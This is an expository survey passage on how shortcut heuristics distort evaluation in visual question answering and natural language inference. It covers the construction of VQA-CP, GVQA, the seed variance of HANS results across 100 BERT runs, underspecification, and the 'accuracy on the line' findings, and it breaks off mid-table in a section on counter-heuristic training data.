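Pairing works best for yes/no questions, because every "yes" then gains a "no". For an open question, the second photograph can bring in any other answer, and that may well be another common one. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, point out that the answers to open questions stayed largely unbalanced. By the count of Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, the share of "2" among training answers to "how many" fell only from 31%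 to 27%. (The 39% that Goyal and colleagues give for the original data seems to come from a different way of counting.)

Since a model still gains by learning the priors that remain, Agrawal and colleagues kept the questions as they were and changed the split.

### Building the split

VQA-CP was built by first pooling the training and validation sets of the older VQA dataset. The official test set couldn't be used because its answers are not public. For VQA v2, pooling gave about 658,000 questions.

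Next they grouped the questions by type and agreed answer. There are 65 types, each defined by a question's first few words, such as "what color is the" or "how many people are in". "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong in the same group if both answers are "white", but in different groups if the dog is black and the plate is white.

A greedy procedure then assigns whole groups to the training or test part, so that no combination of type and answer occurs in both. It takes the groups in turn and puts each one in the test part unless it is already in the training part. Suppose the first group is "what color is the" with the answer "red". The word "red" is now in the test part but missing from the training part. The procedure keeps a list of such missing words, finds the unassigned group that covers most of them, and puts it in the training part. This group might be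 "what color are the" with the answer "red". Once the test part has about a third of the data, all the remaining groups go to training.

VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Leaving aside words like "is" and "the", 99.01% of the words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. So the right answer to a test question nearly always appears in training, but with other types of question. The most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test set. For "what color" questions, "white" and "black" are common in training, while "red" is the most common answer in the test set.

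The kinds of image are the same in training and test. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately kept them the same because they regarded generalisation to new kinds of image as a separate problem. The pooled v2 data has about 123,000 photographs, each with several questions. About 121,000 are in the training part and 98,000 in the test part, so at least 96,000 must be in both. Unfamiliar pictures therefore can't explain a low score on VQA-CP, and unfamiliar words can explain very little of it.

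The heuristic "give the most common training answer for this question type" is, by construction, never right on the test set, so p, the share of agreeing cases in the accuracy formula, is zero. In practice the heuristic scores a little above zero because the scoring gives some credit for minority answers.

### The first scores

Agrawal and colleagues compared this heuristic with a question-only model and four models that use the image. The simplest of the four combines a single summary of the image with a single summary of the question. NMN (Neural Module Networks) assembles a network from small modules according to the grammar of the question. SAN (Stacked Attention Networks) uses the question to weight regions of the image. MCB (Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling) also weights regions, has stronger image features, and won the 2016 VQA Challenge. The last three columns break down the VQA-CP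 v2 score by kind of answer.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Difference | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 23.30 | 19.36% | 11.70% | 2.39% |
| Question only | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.06 | 35.09% | 11.63% | 7.11% |
| Question and image | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.88 | 34.25% | 11.39% | 14.41% |
| NMN | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.15 | 38.94% | 11.92% | 25.72% |
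| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.06 | 38.35% | 11.14% | 21.74% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.38 | 41.01% | 11.96% | 40.57% |

Every score fell by more than 23 points, although the two training sets are almost the same size. The yes/no column is the clearest sign that priors are responsible. A model that simply couldn't interpret the images would guess and score at least 50% on these questions, but no model reached 42%. In v1, accuracy on questions beginning "Is there a" fell by about 70% for all the models, because the usual answer was "no" in training and "yes" in the test.

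On number questions, the models that see the image did no better than the two baselines that don't, but later work suggests they may still have used the image. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, studied UpDn, a widely used model that works from the objects a detector finds in the image. After training on VQA-CP v2, it answered most counting questions with "2". They found that the activation in one dimension of its combined features follows the number of objects in order, except that "2" is out of place. The same misplacement appears in the image features, while the question features show no obvious bias. If they are right, the model does respond to the number of objects, but the skewed training data has distorted that response.

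On the remaining questions, MCB scores 40.57%, only 11 points below its score on the same kind of question in VQA v2. Much of that accuracy must come from the image, since the question-only model scores 7.11%.

The size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a model relies on priors. MCB lost 23.38 points, while the heuristic, which uses only priors, lost 23.30 because it started from a lower score. Each model's lead over the question-only model is more informative. SAN's lead is 9.01 points on both datasets. MCB's lead grows from 16.70 to 20.38, while that of the simple question-and-image model shrinks from 8.60 to 3.78. This suggests that SAN got about as much from the image as before, and that its losses came from the part of its score that the question alone could supply. The subtraction is only a rough guide, because the question-only model is a separate model.

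The ranking of the models changed too. SAN scores higher than NMN on the original VQA dataset (55.86% to 54.83%), but lower on VQA-CP v1 (26.88% to 29.64%), and the same reversal occurs in v2. A developer relying on an ordinary test would therefore choose the model that does worse when the priors change. The evidence for this pair is thin, though. When Agrawal and colleagues made three more versions of the v2 split with different random seeds, SAN's score ranged from 22.69% to 26.07%, a spread larger than NMN's lead. They report NMN on only one split of each dataset.

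### Two training runs and one gap

Each row of the table compares two separately trained models of the same design, one trained and tested on VQA v2 and the other trained and tested on VQA-CP v2. The difference in their scores therefore reflects changes in both the training data and the test data.

To measure the true gap, researchers have to hold back some of the VQA-CP training data and test the same model on it. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) held back 8,000 questions. UpDn scored 64.73% on these and 38.82% on the VQA-CP test set, a gap of 25.91 points. Retrained and tested on VQA v2, it scored 59.93%, so the usual comparison would have given a gap of only 21.11 points.

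The usual comparison gives a smaller figure because VQA-CP's training part is more predictable than VQA v2. Putting whole groups of questions in either training or test leaves fewer answers for each type of question and separates many of the image pairs that made VQA v2 balanced. Random answers drawn according to their training frequencies score 37.62% on questions held back from VQA-CP's training part, compared with 31.98% on VQA v2.

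Most later papers still compare separate training runs. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) tested two newer designs, ViLBERT and ALBEF, which can learn from millions of captioned images before any VQA training. Without this pretraining, a version of ALBEF that writes out its answers scored 61.4% on VQA v2 and 36.6% on VQA-CP. After pretraining on 14 million image–text pairs, it scored 72.1% and 49.6%. Across all the versions they tested, the gap between the two scores stayed between 21.8 and 25.6 points. They conclude that the models still overfit to answer priors and lack sufficient visual grounding. This is probably true, but the steady gap is weak evidence for it, for the same reason that MCB's gap is. The 13-point rise on VQA-CP suggests that pretraining improved the model's use of the image.

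### GVQA: recognising first, answering second

Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, GVQA (Grounded Visual Question Answering), to do better on their split. They reasoned that a question indicates both what to look for in the image and what kind of answer is acceptable, and that ordinary models don't separate the two. After training on many images of white plates, such a model links "what color" directly to "white". GVQA handles these two kinds of information in separate components.

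For "What color is the dog?", the first component gets the question without its opening words, so it can't learn which answers usually follow them. It locates the relevant part of the image and scores about 2,000 concepts, and might pick out "black", "dog" and "furry". The second component gets the whole question but not the image, and predicts only which of 50 clusters the answer belongs to, in this case colours. A third component combines the two results and answers "black". The model handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", a rule based on parts of speech extracts "shorts", and the model answers "yes" if it recognises shorts in the image.

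GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN, whose attention mechanism it uses. Its lead over SAN averaged 7.14 points across the four versions of the split. MCB scored higher than GVQA on v2, at 36.33%, but lower on v1.

Nearly all of GVQA's lead over SAN comes from yes/no questions, on which it scored 57.99% and SAN 38.35%. On the "other" questions, where the separation of concepts from plausible answers ought to matter most, the scores were 22.14% and 21.74%. Experiments on v1 with altered versions of GVQA give the same impression:

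| Version of GVQA, on VQA-CP v1 | Overall | Yes/no | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 39.23% | 64.72% | 24.86% |
| First component also sees the opening words | 33.55% | 51.64% | 24.43% |
| Learned question encoder replaces the yes/no rule | 27.28% | 35.96% | 24.85% |
| Learned question encoder replaces the answer clusters | 39.40% | 64.72% | 25.33% |

Without its rule for yes/no questions, GVQA is barely better than SAN, which scored 26.88%. Hiding the opening words also helps, but mostly on yes/no questions. Predicting a cluster of plausible answers doesn't change accuracy, although it makes the model's errors easier to trace. So the results support treating a yes/no question as a check for a named concept much more than they support the general idea behind the design.

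On VQA v2, GVQA scored 48.24% and SAN 52.02%. Agrawal and colleagues expected a loss on the ordinary datasets, since SAN can use priors there that GVQA avoids. But GVQA's need to learn explicit concept labels also lowered its score. It was better than SAN on yes/no questions but 9 points worse on "other" questions, and a version that didn't have to learn those labels recovered about half of the 9 points.

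### Is it a mistake to use a prior?

If priors improve accuracy on ordinary data, a good model may not need to avoid them. Hudson and Manning suggest that VQA-CP may penalise models unfairly. They write that without other information, an educated guess is "a legitimate choice", and that people make such guesses too. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" Without context, the sensible answer is the current president, though the answer would be different in a conversation about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*.

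The shift in VQA-CP is also artificial. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) objects to handmade shifts in general on these grounds. If the procedure happens to put "what color is the" questions with the answer "yellow" in the test part, the training part will have no questions of that type about ordinary yellow bananas.

Bayes' rule helps to show how far the objection goes. The odds between two answers after seeing the image are

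odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image is under one answer than under the other. Suppose that 60% of the training answers to a type of question are "white" and 1% are "red", so the odds are 60 to 1 in favour of white. A blurred image that is ten times as probable if the object is red leaves white ahead by 6 to 1, and "white" is the right guess. A clear image might be 6,000 times as probable if the object is red, which puts red ahead by 100 to 1.

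A model that uses priors correctly will therefore lose some accuracy when they change, but mainly on unclear images. The best defence of VQA-CP is that it tests whether the image can override the prior, and a good model should let a clear image do so however useful the prior usually is. The later test set in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) follows the same principle. But VQA-CP's scores don't separate clear images from unclear ones, so they don't show how much of a drop is excusable. GVQA's better yes/no score doesn't settle this either, because random guessing would get at least 50%. Most of the improvement from 38.35% to 57.99% could therefore come from dropping the prior rather than from recognising more in the images.

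Doing well on VQA-CP also takes more than this defence implies. Because whole groups of questions move together, a test answer never appears in training for its question type, except where the people who answered disagreed. Suppose "red" is a test answer for "What color is the car?" A learner that took the training frequencies at face value would never give that answer, even when shown a bright red car, because no evidence from the image can raise a probability of zero. To succeed, it has to transfer what it learned about red from other types of question and treat the absence of red from this one as an accident. The procedure takes care to cover the test words in training so that this transfer is possible. People would make it easily, and it is fair to want it from a model, but a model that fails to make it may still be looking at the image.

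Agrawal and colleagues propose that future models should fall back on priors, such as that the sky is usually blue, when the image leaves the answer uncertain. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) likewise distinguishes harmful bias from useful context. If a question contains "large or small", the answer should be one of those two words, but a model that discards this context along with the bias may answer "yes".

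### How the design differs from HANS

People wrote the questions in VQA-CP about ordinary photographs, and the training and test questions come from the same pool. Rare sentence constructions, which may account for some of the failures on HANS, are therefore unlikely to explain failures on VQA-CP. The heuristic of giving the usual answer also applies much more broadly, to questions about colours, sports, rooms, animals and numbers, while HANS has 30 constructions with a small vocabulary.

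HANS, however, gives a more precise diagnosis than VQA-CP. Its templates show that BERT fails on every passive but gets some conjunctions right. A wrong answer on VQA-CP could come from the question's opening words, from the rest of the question, or from distorted image features of the kind that Zhao and Jiang describe. Teney and colleagues also criticize VQA-CP for controlling only one correlation, between opening words and answers. The split is not designed to expose a model that has learned to answer "frisbee" whenever there is a dog on grass.

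HANS doesn't change the training data, so researchers can run it on any model trained on MNLI and compare the model's MNLI and HANS scores directly. VQA-CP requires training a new model on its own training split, and a model trained on the full VQA v2 training and validation data has already been trained on the test answers.

The most important difference between HANS and VQA-CP is the mix of cases. Half of the pairs in HANS agree with the heuristic, so a model that always rejected entailment would get all of those wrong. VQA-CP's test part has almost no agreeing cases. Its answer frequencies are roughly the inverse of those in the training part, so a model can raise its test score just by avoiding the usual training answers. Several later methods did so, deliberately or not.

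## Comparing many trained models: does in-distribution accuracy predict out-of-distribution accuracy?

Nearly all the HANS scores above come from a single training run of each model. One run is not enough, because repeated runs differ far more on HANS than on MNLI. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run used the same pretrained weights, data and settings. The runs differed only in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

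MNLI accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Accuracy on the conflicting lexical overlap cases in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%.

| Conflicting cases in HANS | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
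| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

In the original HANS results, the BERT that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019 scored 0% both on passives and on pairs with subject and object swapped. The score on passives is typical of BERT trained this way, since none of the 100 runs got above 4%. But another run with the same data got 66.2% of the swapped pairs right, so the 0% on those was partly bad luck.

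The spread in scores on conflicting cases does not come mainly from some runs answering "non-entailment" more often on all pairs, though doing so could raise a run's score. Every run got between 93% and 98% of the agreeing lexical overlap cases right. The run that scored 55% on conflicting cases therefore rejected at most 7% of the agreeing ones, so it could tell the two kinds apart to some extent. The run that scored 5% rejected both kinds about equally often.

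The spread also makes single-run comparisons nearly useless on these cases. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two single runs of the same model has a standard deviation of about 17 points. A new training method that beats BERT by 15 points, with one run of each, may have changed nothing. Even with five runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 7.6 points. (Keeping only the run with the best HANS score is no solution, since it turns the OOD test into a tool for choosing models.)

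### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give a general account of such results in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Testing on that data does not favour any of these models, so arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets.

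They contrast this with what they call structural failure, where the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. One of their examples is a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink may carry information that the picture of the lesion lacks, so a model that ignored it would score lower on the ordinary test. All well-trained models should then share the defect, whereas under underspecification only some do. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat variation between identically trained models as the sign of underspecification.

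By this standard, HANS mostly reveals underspecification. The lexical overlap heuristic is wrong on about a tenth of the MNLI training pairs it applies to, so a model that worked out who did what to whom could drop the heuristic without losing accuracy on MNLI, and might gain slightly. VQA-CP is closer to structural failure, because a model that never used answer priors would lose accuracy on ordinary data.

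The passives don't fit either description well. All 100 runs fail on them, which looks structural, but failing on passives doesn't help a model on MNLI. A simpler explanation is that all the runs start from the same pretrained weights, so they are not independent samples of what BERT could learn. If those weights make it hard to learn the right treatment of passives, every run will fail on them. McCoy, Min and Linzen expected even more variation if pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues replicated the instability on inference tests and found that the pretraining seed does matter.

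Models with similar in-distribution scores can also differ widely on tests other than HANS. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' scores and human scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. In a test of image classifiers, 50 copies of one model had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs.

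### How much of the variation is noise

Some variation in accuracy between runs comes only from the test set's finite size. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated this noise from real differences between models. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and divided the test set into two halves. If some runs were really better, they should do well on both halves. The best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

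His explanation is that fully trained runs make nearly independent errors. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get example i wrong, and let n be the number of examples. If errors on different examples are independent across runs, then

variance of test accuracy = (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Any variance above what the formula predicts points to real differences between runs. For CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimated that with an unlimited supply of similar test images, the standard deviation across runs would be 0.033 points.

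The same formula applies to the 100 BERTs. On average, two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI development examples, so they can differ in correctness on at most 6.9%. The chance that two runs differ in correctness on example i is 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), and with 9,815 examples this limits the standard deviation from noise to about 0.19 points. A hundred draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would typically span 0.9 points. The measured range was 1.2 points, so most of the variation on MNLI could be noise.

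Noise explains almost none of the variation between runs on HANS. If errors on the 5,000 conflicting lexical overlap pairs were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 0.7 points, but the measured value is 12 points. The errors are far from independent, because a run that fails on one subject-object swap tends to fail on others.

Jordan found the same contrast in vision, though the differences were much smaller. He trained 1,000 copies of a classifier on ImageNet. The real differences in accuracy between them had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points on a test set of sketches of the same kinds of object. He writes that the reason for the larger spread on sketches is unknown. Underspecification is an obvious candidate, since training on photographs constrains how a model treats photographs more than how it treats sketches.

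Fine-tuned language models can also differ in their scores on the ordinary test. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. He estimated the real standard deviation at 0.21 points for the smaller version, the size McCoy, Min and Linzen used, and 2.08 points for the larger.

### Do the runs fall into separate groups?

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that fine-tuning can end in many different local minima, settings of the weights from which no small change reduces the training error. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on the same 100 models. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they built intermediate models with weights αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where α is between 0 and 1. They then measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model fits the data better. If the loss rises in the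 middle, a barrier separates the two models.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five best and the five worst runs on conflicting lexical overlap cases. They found low barriers within each group and high ones between the groups, even though they measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples. Sorting all 100 runs by the barriers between them gave two clusters:

| | Larger cluster (88 runs) | Smaller cluster (12 runs) |
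|---|---|---|
| Mean MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on conflicting lexical overlap cases | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on those cases | 11.0 | 3.3 |

No run in the smaller cluster got more than about 16% of those cases right. More training probably wouldn't help these runs. In a parallel experiment on duplicate questions, models near the border between clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, but models deep inside a cluster moved further into it.

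The clusters are real, but membership explains only about 30% of the variance in lexical overlap accuracy, as calculated from the means and standard deviations in the table. The rest is within the clusters, mostly among the 88 runs in the larger one. The smaller cluster has only 12 runs and does slightly worse on MNLI, so its runs may be slightly less well trained. Juneja and colleagues correctly respond that the clusters differ more clearly on HANS than on MNLI. RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, did better on these cases and formed no clear clusters, so the pattern may be specific to BERT.

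Most surprisingly, runs that did well on the conflicting constituent cases tended to do worse on MNLI and on most other parts of HANS. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that these runs avoid the constituent heuristic because they haven't learned to recognise constituents. If so, a higher score on this part of HANS can reflect weaker knowledge of syntax. "Generalising" would also be a misleading name for the larger cluster, since its runs would have replaced a cruder heuristic with one that requires some grammar.

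Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in BERT the runs differ. They took the ten best and ten worst runs on conflicting lexical overlap cases, joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another, and measured the hybrid's MNLI accuracy. Joining them in the first three quarters of the network barely reduced accuracy, whichever models they combined. When the join was later, hybrids of a good run and a bad run lost a lot of accuracy, while hybrids of two good or two bad runs still worked. A statistical comparison of the models' internal states located the difference in the same layers.

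The early layers are interchangeable, as expected, since all the runs share their pretrained weights. The late layers are more informative because runs with nearly identical MNLI accuracy differ there in how they process even ordinary MNLI sentences. However, the experiment used only runs from the extremes of the range, and the 80 runs in between may not separate as clearly.

### Accuracy on the line

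Runs of one model with equal ID accuracy can thus have very different OOD accuracy. Comparisons of different models, however, have often suggested that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variance. For satellite photographs from later years, with accuracy measured on the region of the world where it was lowest, the line explained 98.4%.

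The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy with its probit, written Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. They then fitted

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

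More training data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but seldom off it. A model's effective robustness is its OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy.

If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model on the line with 84.1% ID accuracy has 69.1% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% has 93.3%. Their gaps are 15.0 and 4.4 points, but neither model has any effective robustness because both lie on the line. A third model with 84.1% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 5.9 points, even though its gap of 9.1 points is about twice that of the second model. A smaller gap may therefore mean only that a model is better at the task overall.

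Effective robustness corrects for this, but the result depends on which models are used to fit the line. Miller and colleagues found that, on wildlife camera photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. A model can also rise above the line because its pretraining data resembled the OOD test, even if it still relies on a spurious heuristic.

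The line seems to conflict with the results for the 100 BERTs, which have about the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. This is partly because Miller and colleagues included both very weak and very strong models, and across such a range, differences in general quality outweigh other differences. Among models with similar ID accuracy, the relationship mostly disappears even for images. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on damaged images across 50 copies of one model, and Jordan found that ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on sketches.

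The kind of shift matters more. A test set that repeats the original collection procedure changes the images a little, but there is no obvious reason for it to contain many more cases where a given heuristic fails. In the accuracy formula, p stays roughly the same while a and c fall together, so a better model should do better on both tests. HANS and VQA-CP, by contrast, are designed to change p.

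Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, a model must detect tumours in slides from a hospital that was not in its training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten runs, so random seeds don't fully explain it.

### How the trend can reverse

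The choice of test cases can even change which of two models looks better. Suppose 80% of the cases in an OOD test are agreeing and 20% are conflicting. Model A gets 90% of the agreeing cases and 20% of the conflicting cases right, while Model B gets 80% and 50%. The last three columns give the models' overall accuracy on tests with different shares of agreeing cases.

| Model | Agreeing cases | Conflicting cases | 95% agreeing | 80% agreeing | 50% agreeing |
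|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 86.5% | 76% | 55% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 78.5% | 74% | 65% |

Model A, which relies more on the heuristic, scores 76% on the OOD test, and model B scores 74%. Model A would score higher on any test with more than 75% agreeing cases. If 95% of the cases in the training data are agreeing, model A also has the higher ID accuracy, and a plot of OOD against ID accuracy for the two models shows a rising line. If the OOD test were half conflicting cases, as HANS is, the same two models would produce a falling line.

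Out-of-distribution accuracy sometimes falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, even on real data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin, Oh and Abbasnejad compared a more diverse set of models than earlier studies had. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues summarise the results in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), saying that strong positive correlations are common but a fraction of real datasets show other patterns. The selection of models matters for the same reason as the selection of cases. If developers train every model in the same standard way, all of them may rely on a heuristic to a similar degree and differ mainly in quality. A negative correlation can appear only if some of the models use the heuristic less.

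*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise can also reverse the trend. The result requires both wrong labels in the training data and nuisance features, which carry no real information about the label. To fit a wrongly labelled example, a model has to use something other than the real signal, and it can use the nuisance features. This may do little harm on ID data but a lot when the nuisance features change. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the OOD error that depends on the noise and the nuisance features. They add that spurious features can have the same effect by overshadowing the more complex signal. A falling line therefore doesn't prove that a heuristic is responsible, since noisy labels and irrelevant features can be enough to produce one.

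### What a total can hide

Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether standard benchmarks with rising lines also contain groups of cases like the 20% in the example. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of these examples, of a chosen size, on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with ID accuracy. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation. They measured the final correlation on other models, to check that the pattern did not hold only for the models used in the search.

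The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| OOD test set | Examples | Largest subset with a falling trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Objects in photographs from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 |
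| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

For the X-rays, the correlation across models is 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The correlation remained strongly positive on random subsets. When Salaudeen and colleagues used entirely different model families for the search and the final measurement, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusions held.

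A spurious correlation may affect only a minority of the 55,000 X-rays. The trend on the subset is an average, so better models can do worse on it overall because they do worse on a small share of the images, even if the rest show no trend. The correlation also measures how consistent the trend is, not its size. Better models could be a fraction of a point worse on the subset, or 20 points worse.

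The search also does not identify the cause of the negative correlations. Wrong labels in the test set are another possible cause. In a task with two answers, a better model contradicts wrong labels more often, so its measured accuracy on mislabelled examples falls as its ID accuracy rises. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation with a control in which they selected the examples that models most often got wrong. The correlations were near zero instead of negative. This rules out that OODSelect just collects the hardest examples. It is weaker evidence against label errors, because when nearly every model fails on an example, there is little variation in accuracy to correlate with ID accuracy.

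Salaudeen and colleagues have some evidence that the X-ray subset is medically coherent. A category of less common conditions of the lining of the lung appears in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a modest but reliable difference. There is no such description for the tumour slides. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the rising line "is often" an artifact of aggregation. They changed this to "can be" in the version published at NeurIPS, and the new wording fits the evidence better.

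The method is hard to apply to models with unknown training data. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on these tasks, and found a strong positive correlation (0.62 to 1.00) between accuracy on the ID examples and accuracy on the selected subsets. They warn against reading this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have seen neither set, which would make both OOD, or may have trained on the public datasets, which would make neither OOD.

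Some methods estimate a model's OOD accuracy from unlabelled examples, for instance by using the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of these methods, reports that they fail on datasets where groups of examples differ in a strong spurious correlation. They did much better on groups without one, such as single categories of object. Confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy when there is a strong spurious correlation because a model that follows a heuristic would be expected to give confident wrong answers.

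### Four explanations of a gap, and how to separate them

A model's accuracy can be lower on an OOD test because it relies on a heuristic, but also because the test items are harder, the model lacks knowledge they require, or their labels follow a different standard from the training labels. Each of these other causes requires its own control.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
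|---|---|---|
| Harder items | Agreeing cases with the same vocabulary, length and construction | Accuracy is low on these too |
| Missing knowledge | Another task that needs the same knowledge, or brief training on the construction | The model fails the other task, or learns only slowly |
| Label mismatch | Fresh labels from several people under the training instructions | People disagree with the test labels |
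| Heuristic | Change the cue the heuristic uses while the right answer stays the same | The model's answers follow the cue |

Difficulty alone can't explain the HANS results, because the 100 BERTs' average accuracy on conflicting cases was well below the 50% that guessing would give. Wrong labels could also push accuracy below chance, but only if they were consistently wrong in the same direction.

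Missing knowledge is harder to rule out because it can produce the same errors as the heuristic, but repeated runs help. On subject-object swaps, one run scored 66.2%, so BERT's pretrained weights and the MNLI data are enough to learn something about the distinction, and the runs that scored 0% can't have failed for lack of them. A score of 66.2% is not far above chance, though, so it doesn't prove full knowledge. No run succeeded on passives, so missing knowledge remains a good explanation there.

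Label mismatch affects natural data more than HANS, whose templates determine the correct label. All 100 BERTs got the same 526 MNLI development examples wrong, and McCoy, Min and Linzen think some of those examples are mislabelled. In one pair labelled entailment, the hypothesis attributes a figure to "the report", though the premise mentions no report. Other pairs in the group have high word overlap but are not entailed, so the heuristic has a small effect even on the ordinary test.

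The most direct test for a heuristic is to vary its cue by degrees, as Rajaee and colleagues did for word overlap. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for sound classifiers that learn each new class from one or five recordings, does this with background noise. In its ordinary OOD test, a recording often shares its background with examples of a different class, and in a harder version this happens as often as possible. Accuracy fell from the ID test to the ordinary OOD test, and fell again in the harder version. If the recordings are otherwise alike, difficult sounds alone would not explain these drops. The drops could still reflect missing knowledge, because a classifier that can't recognise the sound itself has only the background to go on. Researchers have to change the training to find out whether a model could do the task without its heuristic.

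## Training experiments: which changes make models stop using a heuristic

A BERT model that labels every passive in HANS "entailment" may be unable to learn how passives work, or it may not have needed to learn this to do well on MNLI, its training set. Both explanations predict the same wrong answers, so a researcher can test them by retraining the same model design with different data or a different loss (the measure of error that training reduces). If the model then succeeds on HANS, its design was not the obstacle. Continued failure could be due to the design or to too small a change in training.

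### Adding pairs that contradict the heuristic

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs to the MNLI training set for the four models they had tested on HANS. They generated the pairs from the 30 HANS templates, and none was identical to a pair in HANS. The additions made the training set only about 8% larger but removed nearly all of the lexical overlap heuristic's value. The heuristic is right on 89% of the pairs it applies to in MNLI alone, but on only 53% in the enlarged set, where a model that follows it gets about 15,000 training pairs wrong instead of 261.

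The table gives accuracy before and after the addition.

| Model | Conflicting: lexical overlap | Conflicting: subsequence | Conflicting: constituent | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1% → 26% | 2% → 74% | 3% → 100% | 72.4% → 66.0% |
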